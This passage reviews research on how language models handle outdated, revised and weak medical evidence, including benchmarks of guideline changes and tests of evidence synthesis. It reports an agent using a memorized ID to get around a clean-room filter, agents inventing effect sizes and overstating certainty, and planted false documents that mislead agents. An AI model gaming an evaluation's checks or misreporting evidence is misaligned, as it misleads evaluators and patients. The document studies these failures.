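The correct answer depends on the year of the guideline. In 2022, the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity diagnosed obesity at a BMI of 25 or higher, so the woman doesn't qualify. Under its 2024 guideline, doctors should confirm excess fat with another measure, such as waist circumference, and then look for illness linked to that fat. According to the answer key, she has "clinical obesity" under the 2024 guideline.

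The question names the society and the year 2024. The model chooses among the 2024 answer, the 2022 answer, two plausible answers that match neither guideline, and "I do not know". Choosing the 2022 answer repeats a superseded conclusion, while choosing either answer that matches neither guideline is an ordinary mistake. The researchers can change only "2024" to "2022" in the question, which makes the 2022 answer correct. A model that gives the 2024 answer both times can reproduce the current guidance but does not connect it to the year it applied.

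### Changed verdicts in systematic reviews

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, took their questions from Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews in medicine and updates many of them as new studies appear. They collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. GPT-4o-mini turned each review's objective into a yes-or-no question and labeled the review's conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 research questions more than once, and its verdict had changed on 512 of them. These 512 form a second dataset, MedChangeQA. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked its labels by hand.

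Eight models released between 2023 and January 2025 answered the 512 questions without search. The team scored the answers separately against the old and current verdicts, using the F1 score averaged over the three labels. The last three rows of the table give calculated scores for someone with no medical knowledge.

| | Score against old verdicts | Score against current verdicts | Answers matching the old verdict |
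|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Guessing at random | 32.7 | 32.9 | 33.3% |
| Always "not enough information" | 21.1 | 15.9 | 46.3% |
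| Always "supported" | 15.3 | 20.1 | 29.7% |

Six of the eight models scored higher against the old verdicts than against the current ones, and Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight rely on outdated knowledge. The scores are weak evidence for that conclusion, because most of them are about what random guessing would achieve against both sets of verdicts.

A model can also seem to have outdated knowledge because it favors one label. Cochrane answered 237 of the questions with "not enough information" in its old verdicts, but only 160 in its current ones. A model that always gave this answer would therefore score about five points higher against the old verdicts than against the current ones. Only Llama 3.3 has a larger gap, and it scores higher against the current verdicts.

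The models' explanations are better evidence. Vladika's team read many of them and found that wrong answers most often came with references to outdated research, including reviews more than a decade old. One question was whether probiotics reduce the risk of necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, in very premature babies. Mistral 24B answered that they do and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. That review had "strongly" supported a change in practice, but Cochrane's 2023 update rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and called for more large trials.

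### What a changed verdict means

Mistral's claim may well be true, since the 2023 review didn't conclude that probiotics fail, but the confidence behind it is out of date. The labels don't show this change in confidence because "supported" covers both firm and tentative conclusions.

Most often, the experts went from finding too little evidence to reaching a conclusion. In 2006 Cochrane found very little direct evidence on whether people with sickle cell disease should routinely take drugs to prevent malaria in places where malaria is common. By 2019 it had concluded that they should. The 2006 review described the available studies fairly, and nothing in it turned out to be false.

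GPT-4o gave the current answer to this question, that people with sickle cell disease are at higher risk of severe malaria. It could have produced that answer from general medical knowledge, without any information about the update. A current answer is therefore weak evidence that a model's output reflects the newer research, at least when most people would have guessed the revised conclusion.

A cleaner test would use only reversals, in which experts first recommended something and later advised against it. In those cases, a model that repeats the old answer is more likely to mislead someone.

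### Successive versions of guidelines

Guan's team built TempoMed-Bench, a test published in May 2026, from guidelines that professional societies had revised. They started with about 23,000 papers, used language models to link each guideline to its earlier versions, and extracted 721 changed recommendations. A second model checked that each pair of recommendations dealt with the same decision for the same patients. The Korean obesity question was produced this way.

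All 14 models in the main comparison chose current guidance much more often than earlier guidance. GPT-4.1 chose the current answer 71% of the time and the earlier one 17%, and GPT-5 had almost the same results. Even Llama 3.2 3B, which chose earlier guidance more often than any other model, chose current guidance about twice as often.

When the question named the earlier year instead, each model's accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its accuracy on current guidance. In one run, GPT-5 answered 80% of the current questions correctly and 38% of the earlier-year ones, while GPT-4.1 fell from 78% to 27%. Guessing among the four possible answers to each medical question would get 25%.

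Guan and colleagues suggest that models may forget older guidance during training, but the way the questions were written could explain part of the gap. The Korean woman's large waist, diabetes and fatty liver all matter more under the 2024 guideline, and the 2024 answer is the longest and most thorough of the options. Another published example, about safety checklists in radiotherapy, has the same feature. A model that picked the most thorough answer would do well on current guidance and badly on earlier guidance. The team shuffled the options, but that doesn't remove this clue.

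A second experiment avoids the problem by asking yes-or-no questions. The team selected guideline changes with exactly two versions and, for each year from 2000 to 2026, asked five models whether each recommendation was in force. Ideally, a model would accept the old recommendation until the year of the update and the new one from then on.

The published percentages imply 55 such changes. GPT-5 switched cleanly from the old recommendation to the new one in only 5 cases. In 3 of those it switched in the wrong year, so it evidently had both answers but attached the wrong dates to them. In another 7 cases it accepted only the new recommendation, whatever the year. Its answers followed no consistent pattern in the other 43.

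This standard is too strict. Each change involves 54 answers, and a few errors could break the pattern. The ideal pattern also requires a model to accept the old recommendation as far back as 2000, but the oldest guidelines in the benchmark date from 2001, so a model would lose credit for correctly answering that no such guideline existed yet. The failure to date guidance is probably real, given how often GPT-5's answers changed from year to year, but 5 in 55 likely understates its ability.

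### Why the two tests seem to conflict

On the Cochrane questions, most models were slightly closer to the old answers than to the current ones. On the guideline questions, all of them chose the current answers clearly more often. The choice of models doesn't explain this difference, because GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B were tested on both sets. GPT-4o scored three points higher against Cochrane's old answers than against the current ones. On the guideline questions, it chose the current guideline 45% of the time and the earlier one 8% of the time, and mostly answered "I do not know" otherwise.

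The Cochrane prompts included only a question about what the research supports. Cochrane's verdicts are about whether the evidence is sufficient, so a model's answer could reflect all the relevant studies and still differ from Cochrane's on what counts as "not enough information". The guideline test is about what doctors should do, and it includes both the old and the new instruction in full. Recognizing the right instruction is easier than judging whether evidence is sufficient, especially when the question includes the society and the year.

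The measures differ too. Guan's team counted how often a model chose each answer, which separates outdated answers from other mistakes. The two F1 scores in the Cochrane test can't separate them when both scores are near chance.

Neither test shows that models generally favor outdated conclusions, and the guideline test is fairly strong evidence that they don't. Only the guideline test supports the finding that models can't date the information they've learned.

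Both tests show that models handle newer conclusions worse than older ones. Across the full set of Cochrane questions, the average score for every year after 2016 was lower than for any year before 2016, although the models' training data ran to about 2023. Accuracy on current guidelines also declined gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the knowledge cutoff. A model can be less familiar with a new conclusion than with the one it replaced, even when the new one was published several years before the model's training data ends.

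### Recent changes and newer models

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) compared recent reversals in medicine with long-settled ones. In one reversal, experts stopped recommending routine beta-blockers after a heart attack for patients whose hearts still pump normally. In June 2026 the team tested six open models and a set of hosted models that included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5.

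The 12 models in the comparison gave the current answer to between 88% and 100% of 33 settled questions, but to only 61% to 90% of 87 questions about recent changes. GPT-4o scored 100% on the settled questions and 76% on the recent ones. DeepSeek-V3 did best on the recent questions, with 90%, and Qwen 2.5 7B did worst, with 61%, compared with 97% on the settled ones. The two sets cover different treatments, so the recent questions may have been harder. But these results agree much better with the guideline test than with the Cochrane test, and here the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

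The team also tested GPT-5.5, which answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the field. But when shown one outdated document, it changed most of its correct medical answers.

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) includes the newest models in any of these tests. Epstein, an Australian family doctor, wrote 142 questions about the country's current clinical rules, such as who qualifies for a subsidized drug and when a child needs a vaccine. Between July and October 2026, 28 models answered them without search. GPT-6 Astra Pro got 92.7% right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 86.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick came last with 51.5%.

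Many of these rules are administrative and have little to do with research findings. Wrong answers also aren't necessarily outdated ones. Epstein looked for the causes of the 571 wrong answers given by the ten models tested in July, but could trace only 153. Of those, 66% gave an earlier Australian rule, 22% gave another country's rule, and the rest matched no rule anywhere. Superseded rules therefore account for at least 18% of all wrong answers, and perhaps far more.

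All 28 models wrongly answered a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, and 25 of them gave the previous recommendation. Models can therefore score well overall even when nearly all of them have missed a particular change, and a user could not tell which answer was affected.

### Out-of-date answer keys

Answer keys can also become outdated. Epstein's key originally gave ten years as the minimum length of preventive treatment for a teenager who has had acute rheumatic fever without heart disease. That figure came from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had reduced it to five years in 2020. As a result, 19 of the 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current figure, and eight were marked right for giving the old one. Epstein found the mistake and corrected the scores in October 2026.

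*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) examines an older test based on American cancer guidelines. Experts found that 92% of its liver cancer questions still matched the latest guideline, but the guidance on lung cancer had changed drastically. On the lung cancer questions, every model the researchers had trained on newer guidance scored lower than the original model, presumably because the answer key still contained the old answers.

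Anyone reading a low score on a test of medical knowledge should therefore check when the answer key was last updated. As models get better at following revisions, an old key will understate their knowledge more.

### Learning new findings without losing old ones

A developer could try to fix outdated answers by training a model on newer papers, but this can damage its existing knowledge. *SCIENCEMETER* (2025) measures both effects in ten fields, including medicine, psychology, materials science and education. The researchers collected papers from before a model's knowledge cutoff and later papers that cited them. For each paper, they had GPT-4o write one claim that the paper supports and one that it doesn't. They then updated the models with abstracts of the newer papers and checked which claims the models judged correctly and with confidence.

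The main experiment used computer science papers and two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 32B. On average, the best method for keeping old knowledge preserved 85.9% of it, and the best method for adding new knowledge taught the models 71.7% of the new claims. No method did best at everything. After one common kind of training, Llama still judged 86% of the old claims correctly but had learned only 39% of the new ones, and it had become confidently wrong about another 28%.

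For the larger model, putting the new abstracts in the prompt worked better than training, and the model kept 99% of its old knowledge when judging claims. The smaller model did worse with this method. Both models are far behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a leading developer could achieve now.

The trade-off also differs somewhat from the one that matters for revised conclusions, because the questions about old and new papers ask only whether a named paper supports a claim. Cochrane's 2014 review still supports probiotics, so a model that answers yes is correct, even though Cochrane has since changed its verdict. A model could remember both reviews, get a perfect score, and still give the outdated conclusion when a parent asks about probiotics. The researchers also say that contradictions between papers are rare in their data.

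A model may not apply all of a revision even when it is given the updated text. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old recommendation together with text from the updated guideline. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, recognized 98% of 1,709 revisions but included every clinically relevant detail of the update for only 78%. By the same grading, 92% of its answers were clinically correct, so many of the omissions were probably harmless.

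Qwen3-4B, a small model that Zeng's team studied, rarely repeated old advice outright. It kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers. The rate was 10.7% when the guideline had changed only the strength or certainty of its advice, and 3.0% when it had added something new. A model summarizing the probiotics research could easily make this kind of mistake by updating the citation to 2023 but still stating the conclusion with the same confidence as in 2014.

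### Outside medicine

Nearly all of this evidence is about medicine, where official bodies publish numbered versions of their conclusions. Ahmed and colleagues also tested four open models on changes in law, software and online platform rules. One of the legal questions could be about *Chevron*, a doctrine on deference to federal agencies that the US Supreme Court overturned in 2024. Without search, the models gave the current answer to 54–75% of the legal questions, 63–80% of the software questions and 53–73% of the platform questions. *ViAdminShift* (2026) applies the method to Vietnam's 2025 reorganization of its provinces and wards.

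These results suggest that the problem isn't limited to medicine, but they don't show much about research. A court or a government can change the right answer in a day, whereas in most sciences a conclusion loses support gradually, with no clear date of change. There seems to be no comparable test of revised conclusions in psychology or economics, perhaps because it is hard to write an answer key for them.

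Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, analyzed research on why high-temperature superconductors carry electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier theory allowed. Physicists still disagree about which of several explanations is right. The team gathered about 180,000 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year. They then used GPT-5-mini to score how strongly each paper supported each of nine mechanisms. About 5,400 papers supported at least one.

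The scores show that early papers mostly favored the idea that vibrations in the crystal bind electrons into pairs. After the discovery of copper-based superconductors in the late 1980s, support split among several rival mechanisms. The dates came from the publication records, so GPT-5-mini didn't need to recall who believed what in 1975, which avoids the weakness that Guan's team found.

However, physicists also began to study new materials, and the older explanation may still be right for the older ones, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that they changed their minds. Cheng and colleagues therefore separate the materials in part of their analysis. Their sample includes only highly cited papers, so it favors famous work. To check their method, they varied the prompts and the model on 50 papers. The overall pattern of scores held, but models that agree can all be wrong.

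Experts disagree here, so no answer key could show whether the scores are right. A good summary of such a question would report the disagreement. Epstein's test included five questions on which the Australian immunization guideline takes no position, and the models still gave a definite recommendation in 82% of their answers to them. Five questions are too few for a reliable rate, but these models seem worse at reporting that experts haven't decided than at reporting experts' latest decision.

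## Can language models judge study quality when the studies are in front of them?

A model that gives an outdated answer from memory may never have learned about the newer research. Researchers can rule out that explanation by giving the model the studies and asking what they show. In the main test of this kind, from 2025, the best model matched experts' conclusions about 60% of the time. Models did worst when the experts had judged the evidence too weak to give an answer.

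### Reaching a review's conclusion from its own studies

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Three annotators with graduate training looked in each review's abstract for statements comparing a treatment with an alternative and turned each statement into a question, such as whether a vaccine makes cholera more or less common than a placebo does. They then collected the studies behind each statement and kept the question only if studies with usable numbers carried at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis.

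The models received these studies but not the review, and chose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect, or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" meant the reviewers had analyzed the data but couldn't reach a conclusion, while "insufficient data" meant they had too little to analyze.

The team tested 24 models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of its answers matching the expert reviews, and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they were built from, and usually did worse.

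Some of these failures have causes other than poor judgment. The grading required an exact match, so DeepSeek V3 lost credit for one correct answer that it had put in bold. The team had the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies and gave the models abstracts for the rest. Cochrane's reviewers work from whole papers, while abstracts often leave out details like how many participants dropped out, so the models may have lacked the information they needed to identify some flaws.

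### Treating weak evidence as an answer

The models were least accurate when the right answer was "uncertain effect". They rarely chose it and often picked "no difference" instead. To a doctor, "no difference" suggests that two treatments work about equally well, whereas "uncertain effect" means that either could be better.

One question is whether rates of PCR-confirmed infection differed between two Covid-19 policies in a trial in schools. Contacts of an infected person either isolated for ten days or kept attending and took daily tests. The Cochrane reviewers considered the effect uncertain. Staff test data were available from only 76% of the schools that used isolation and 83% of those that used daily testing, and the confidence interval was wide.

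None of the 24 models gave that answer, although the paper's full text was available. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and cited a rate ratio of 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.22). This interval is compatible with anything from 25% fewer infections under daily testing to 22% more, so it doesn't show that the rates were the same. The ratio also covered only symptomatic infections, while the question was about all infections. DeepSeek V3 didn't mention the missing data.

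The models also missed a common statistical mistake. In a trial of the drug methylphenidate for fatigue in Parkinson's disease, fatigue fell significantly in the group that took the drug but not in the placebo group. That doesn't show that the drug works, because two changes of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The Cochrane reviewers compared the groups directly and found no difference. Every model got this question wrong, and DeepSeek V3 repeated the trial's result. The trial's abstract gives no figures for the placebo group, so a model relying on it couldn't have made the comparison itself, but it could have detected that the comparison was missing.

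Models can sometimes be skeptical without a reminder. Another question was whether a way of monitoring feeding in newborns affects their risk of necrotizing enterocolitis. DeepSeek V3 was the only model to answer "uncertain effect", on the grounds that a study of 87 infants with two cases of the disease was too small to settle the matter.

Polzak and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review, but only 41% of the time when none did. They take this as a sign that models struggle to question the studies they read. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek V3 itself judged whether each study agreed. When a question has only one study, this amounts to asking the same model nearly the same question twice.

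In a second experiment, the team told the models to act as Cochrane authors and grade each study's design before answering. Accuracy still depended on how certain the evidence was, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. The models had to summarize each study and then answer from the summaries, so they may have lost important details. Neither set of instructions explained how "uncertain effect" differed from "no difference" or "insufficient data", so a person might also have confused them.

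### Searching without access to the review

In ordinary use, a model also has to find the studies. This is hard to test with Cochrane reviews because an agent with web access can look up the review and copy its conclusion. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tried to prevent such copying with what they call a clean room. A filter checks everything the agent's search tools return and removes results from Cochrane's sites, results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in the heading, and anything published after the review. It also blocks web pages that contain "Cochrane" or the review's title.

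Agents can still get around the filter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had memorized one review's identification number and used it to fetch the review from a public database. The team then blocked that route.

The main test used 268 reviews published after the main models' training cutoffs. Each agent wrote a paragraph answering each review's question. The team split the paragraph into single statements, and another model compared them with the review. Precision was the share of the agent's statements that the review supported, with a penalty for contradictions. Recall was the share of the review's conclusions that the agent covered. OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best clean-room F1, which combines precision and recall, at 0.337.

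Without the filter, the same agent scored 0.508, so much of its apparent skill probably came from finding the review. The filter also blocks some legitimate sources, such as a trial report that mentions Cochrane, and this may explain part of the drop.

Newer models have improved somewhat. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 in the clean room, while six other recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. These scores come from a different set of 185 reviews, so the comparison with 0.337 is rough.

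An F1 of 0.337 sounds worse than it is, because the measure penalizes thorough answers. In the clean room, o3-deep-research made about 30 statements per answer, while the reviews' conclusions contained about 10. Suppose an answer includes all 10 of the review's points and 20 other accurate statements that the review doesn't mention. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/3, so its F1 is

2 × 1/3 × 1 / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5.

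An answer with no errors would therefore score only 0.5. Of the statements that o3-deep-research made, the review supported 45%, didn't address 49%, and contradicted 6%. The contradictions matter most, and 73% of the agent's answers contained at least one.

The agents had more trouble weighing the evidence than finding it. Jung and colleagues examined the records of 20 runs and found problems with combining the evidence in 18 and with finding or choosing sources in 6. Some agents claimed that a treatment works when the evidence was "very uncertain", even after retrieving the Cochrane review itself. Others gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources.

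Gemini 3 Pro, for example, wrote that "high-quality evidence" supports using the DASH diet, which is designed to lower blood pressure, to prevent cardiovascular disease. Cochrane had rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low and called the diet's effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive. The model may have treated good evidence that the diet lowers blood pressure as evidence that it prevents disease.

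Commercial products made similar errors with no filter in place. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522, and about half of its answers contradicted the review at least once. Google's AI Overviews scored 0.384 and contradicted the review in 56% of answers.

### One confident document

An agent may also trust a document because it answers the question directly. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with invented business records rather than research papers. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record gives the answer, but an agent can work it out from a vendor directory, certificate dates and delivery logs. A second set of records leads to the same answer. The researchers then add one short trade article that names the wrong supplier, without changing the other records.

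This one document misled four strong models: Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4, MiMo v2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They solved 82% to 96% of the 100 tasks without it, but only 1% to 26% with it. Each model switched to the document's false answer on between 73% and 98% of the tasks it had originally solved.

Further tests with GPT-5.4 help to explain why:

| What GPT-5.4 had to work with | Correct answers (of 100) |
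|---|---|
| Search, no false document | 81 |
| Search, with the false document | 12 |
| The same, with a general instruction to verify evidence | 28 |
| The same, with instructions that distinguish summaries from underlying records | 67 |
| Search, with the false document and a report stating the right answer | 63 |
| All the records supplied directly, with the false document | 91 |

GPT-5.4 could usually tell that the document was wrong when it was given all the records. When it had to search for them, it tended to stop too early. The false document reduced its average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5 and the number of tasks in which it found a complete set of records from 45 to 16. The more specific instructions helped a lot, but they came close to describing the trap, and an ordinary user wouldn't know to write them.

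A press release or an outdated review could mislead a model summarizing research in the same way. In Ahmed's medical test, an outdated document misled GPT-5.5. But research rarely comes with a complete set of records that proves a summary wrong, and a reader who finds a clear statement in an official report often has good reason to believe it. There was also no comparison with people, who might have stopped searching too.

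The source of the claim made some difference to GPT-5.4's answers. Among the tasks it had originally solved, it adopted the false answer in 84% when the claim came from the trade article and in 54% when it came from a hesitant, anonymous forum post. Presenting the claim as an official audit had almost the same effect as the trade article.

### Conclusions broader than the study

A model can misrepresent even a single sound study by dropping the limits on its findings. If 200 adults in one trial slept better after taking a drug, a summary might state that the drug improves sleep. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries left out whom a finding applied to,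 restated a past-tense result as a present-tense fact, or turned a result into advice.

ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, and most models did so even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

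These figures count changes in wording, so they include some harmless ones. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is broader than any single study could establish, but it is true. The changes matter more when a study is small or nobody has replicated it, because its stated limits may be the only sign that the finding is tentative.

Jung's team found a similar fault in its 2026 tests. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro wrote that programs for young children with obesity "consistently improve" activity, diet and knowledge about obesity. The Cochrane review said only that they "may slightly improve" the children's quality of life. This test compares an answer with a whole review rather than a summary with the paper it summarizes, so it doesn't replicate Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but it suggests that the problem didn't end with the models of early 2025.

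### Rating the risk of bias

Reviewers also judge each trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or conduct distorted the result. Cochrane's current tool has 22 questions in five areas: how researchers assigned people to treatments, whether people received the treatment as planned, whether data are missing, how researchers measured outcomes, and whether they reported results selectively. Flowcharts turn the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk for each area, and then for the whole trial.

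People often disagree when they use this tool. In *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025), two experts independently assessed the same 20 trials. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.40, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.40 means they agree 70% of the time. Both experts saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, which could have brought their answers closer together. Earlier research found a similar kappa, 0.45, among experienced raters.

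The team also compared four older models with experts who had rated 245 trials without AI help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 of 0.71. F1 isn't on the same scale as kappa, so this score doesn't show whether the model disagreed with the experts more than they disagreed with each other.

These models were often too strict. They tended to choose high-risk answers or "no information" even when the paper contained the relevant evidence. The MedEvidence models, by contrast, were usually too trusting. Models may look hard for flaws when asked about them but overlook them when asked what a study found. If so, a user who wants a careful summary should ask about study quality separately.

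In September 2026, Huang, Tang and colleagues reported results for ten newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was fully consistent in only 45% of its assessments. Consistency here means that the model's ratings followed from its own answers under the tool's rules, so the figure doesn't show how often the ratings were right.

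Most of Gemini's inconsistency came from one area, whether participants received the treatment as planned. Its rating there followed from its answers 58% of the time, compared with 88% to 99% in the other four areas. The inconsistency is fairly easy to fix because ordinary software can apply the flowcharts, as Cochrane's own spreadsheet already does for human reviewers. Huang and colleagues found that enforcing the rules this way improved accuracy for every model.

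A separate part of their study, more informative about judgment, uses 1,048 ratings made with an older version of the tool and the passages experts quoted to justify them. Even when the models picked out nearly the same passage as the experts, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a different rating in 19% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 27% and Baichuan M2, a medical model, in 40%. Two experts with the same passage would sometimes disagree too, but the study doesn't measure how often.

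Huang's team also calls 32% to 48% of all ratings "blind guesses", meaning that the rating was correct but the model's quotation didn't closely match the experts'. That label seems too harsh, because a paper can contain more than one passage that justifies a rating, and the share of blind guesses depends heavily on how close a match the team required. For Gemini 3 Flash, it was 46.5% under the strictest standard and 3.1% under the loosest.

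### When reviewers disagree too

Experts disagree, so a model that departs from one review isn't necessarily wrong. One MedEvidence question is whether closing a small hole in the heart prevents strokes better than drugs do. A 2015 Cochrane review of three trials found no difference. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" because one trial had found a benefit in some of its analyses, and the benchmark counted this as wrong. In 2017, new trials and longer follow-up showed that closing the hole prevents strokes in carefully selected patients. DeepSeek V3's answer fits this later evidence better than the review's does, although the analyses it relied on are more prone to bias than the trial's main analysis.

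Some apparent contradictions are differences in scope. In one example from Jung's team, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials of early open surgery for bleeding in the brain found no significant benefit. The team classed this as reversing a review's conclusion that surgery to remove the clot may help. But the statement was about one kind of surgery and the review covered several, so both could be true. Even the two doctors who checked the grading agreed only 69% of the time on whether a review supported, contradicted or didn't address a statement.

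Unclear questions also cause disagreement. Van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, had five models apply a checklist for how fully studies report their statistical methods. Kappa between the models and a human rater ranged from 0.31 to 0.52. After the team clarified the checklist, kappa rose to between 0.41 and 0.73, partly because they had dropped some of the most troublesome items.

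The language models were too lenient on one of the dropped items, which was whether a paper included plots of the results for every statistical model tested. They often answered yes after finding a single plot, and they agreed with the human rater only about 10% of the time, far less often than expected by chance.

Differences of opinion can't explain all of the mismatches. If they did, models would be too cautious about as often as they were too confident, but in MedEvidence the models clearly leaned towards firm answers. Reasonable readers might disagree about the Covid-19 trial in schools, but then at least a few of the 24 models should have sided with Cochrane, and none did. Some errors also aren't matters of opinion, such as reporting an effect size that none of the sources contain.

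A fairer test would have several expert teams judge the same studies and check whether models disagree with the experts more than the experts disagree with each other. Jung's team considered a human comparison too difficult because a Cochrane review can take more than two years. The comparison would be much easier with MedEvidence, since each of its reviews includes at most 12 studies and the questions have short answers. If experts worked from the same texts as the models, their scores would show how much of the 37% gap is due to poor judgment by the models.

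## Why do discredited and outdated findings persist in model answers?

A discredited finding can enter a model's answer from its training text or from search results. The way developers train models to write may then make the finding sound better supported than it is. Researchers have measured some of these causes directly. Others are inferences from experiments on other questions, and a few are conjecture.

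### Old claims outnumber their corrections

Papers cite a famous finding approvingly for years before anyone corrects it, and the correction usually appears in a separate document. Suppose 100 papers a year cite a finding for 15 years, then a large replication fails and papers keep citing the finding at the same rate. The table shows how many papers mention the failure if 20% of the new ones do, roughly the share for Baumeister's 1998 paper on ego depletion. The last column uses 72%, the share of citations that mentioned the retraction of Wakefield's paper on vaccines and autism.

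| Years after the failed replication | All papers citing the finding | Papers mentioning the failure, at 20% | Papers mentioning the failure, at 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 20 (1.3%) | 72 (4.5%) |
| 5 | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 360 (18%) |
| 15 | 3,000 | 300 (10%) | 1,080 (36%) |

Papers that mention the failure can never make up more than 20% of the total at the lower rate, and would take about 34 years to reach half at the higher rate. A model trained on all of these papers would therefore learn the finding mostly from papers that don't mention the failure, even if scientists reacted unusually well. The example leaves out newspapers, textbooks and blogs, which have widely covered the failure to replicate ego depletion but ignore most failed replications.

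The imbalance can also build up quickly. A 2025 study of ChatGPT in education had 504 citations when its journal retracted it less than a year after publication, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *Integrity Breach*.

Real training text seems to lean toward older work too. Vladika and colleagues counted how often the titles of Cochrane reviews appeared in Dolma, a public collection of training text for the OLMo models. The average count fell almost steadily with each later publication year. The team suggests that this is one reason models give outdated answers, but OLMo 2 matched Cochrane's current verdicts better than the old ones, which fits that explanation poorly. Cochrane also often keeps the same title when it updates a review, so a title count can't always separate mentions of the old version from mentions of the new one.

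### Does repetition decide what a model recalls?

Language models answer simple factual questions more accurately when the relevant facts appear more often in their training data, and research suggests the link is probably causal. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a trivia question, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM-176B, a large open model from 2022, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

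The team checked in two ways whether questions about rare facts are just harder. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The team also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. Accuracy fell significantly on the questions that had lost many documents.

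More recent evidence comes from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, who asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of published works and others fewer than 50. Software compared each reference with public databases and scored its accuracy from 0 to 1. For 16 of the models, the team fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

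where P is the model's number of parameters (its adjustable weights), S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula explained about 60% of the variation in accuracy. In a simpler straight-line fit, a topic with ten times as much literature scored about 0.08 higher, while a Llama model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.22 higher. Larger models should therefore recall more of the obscure corrections that smaller ones miss. But S measures the size of a topic, and a failed replication can be obscure even in a very large field.

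Frequency in training text may also help explain why models favor famous papers. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counts how often randomly chosen Wikidata entries appear in OLMo's training text, and uses these counts to explain which entries the models judge to be more popular.

The newest models may have stored a correction but fail to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without time to reason they couldn't reliably answer ordinary questions about 25% to 33% of them. For leading models, popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage, but often by more than 25 in recall.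 When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

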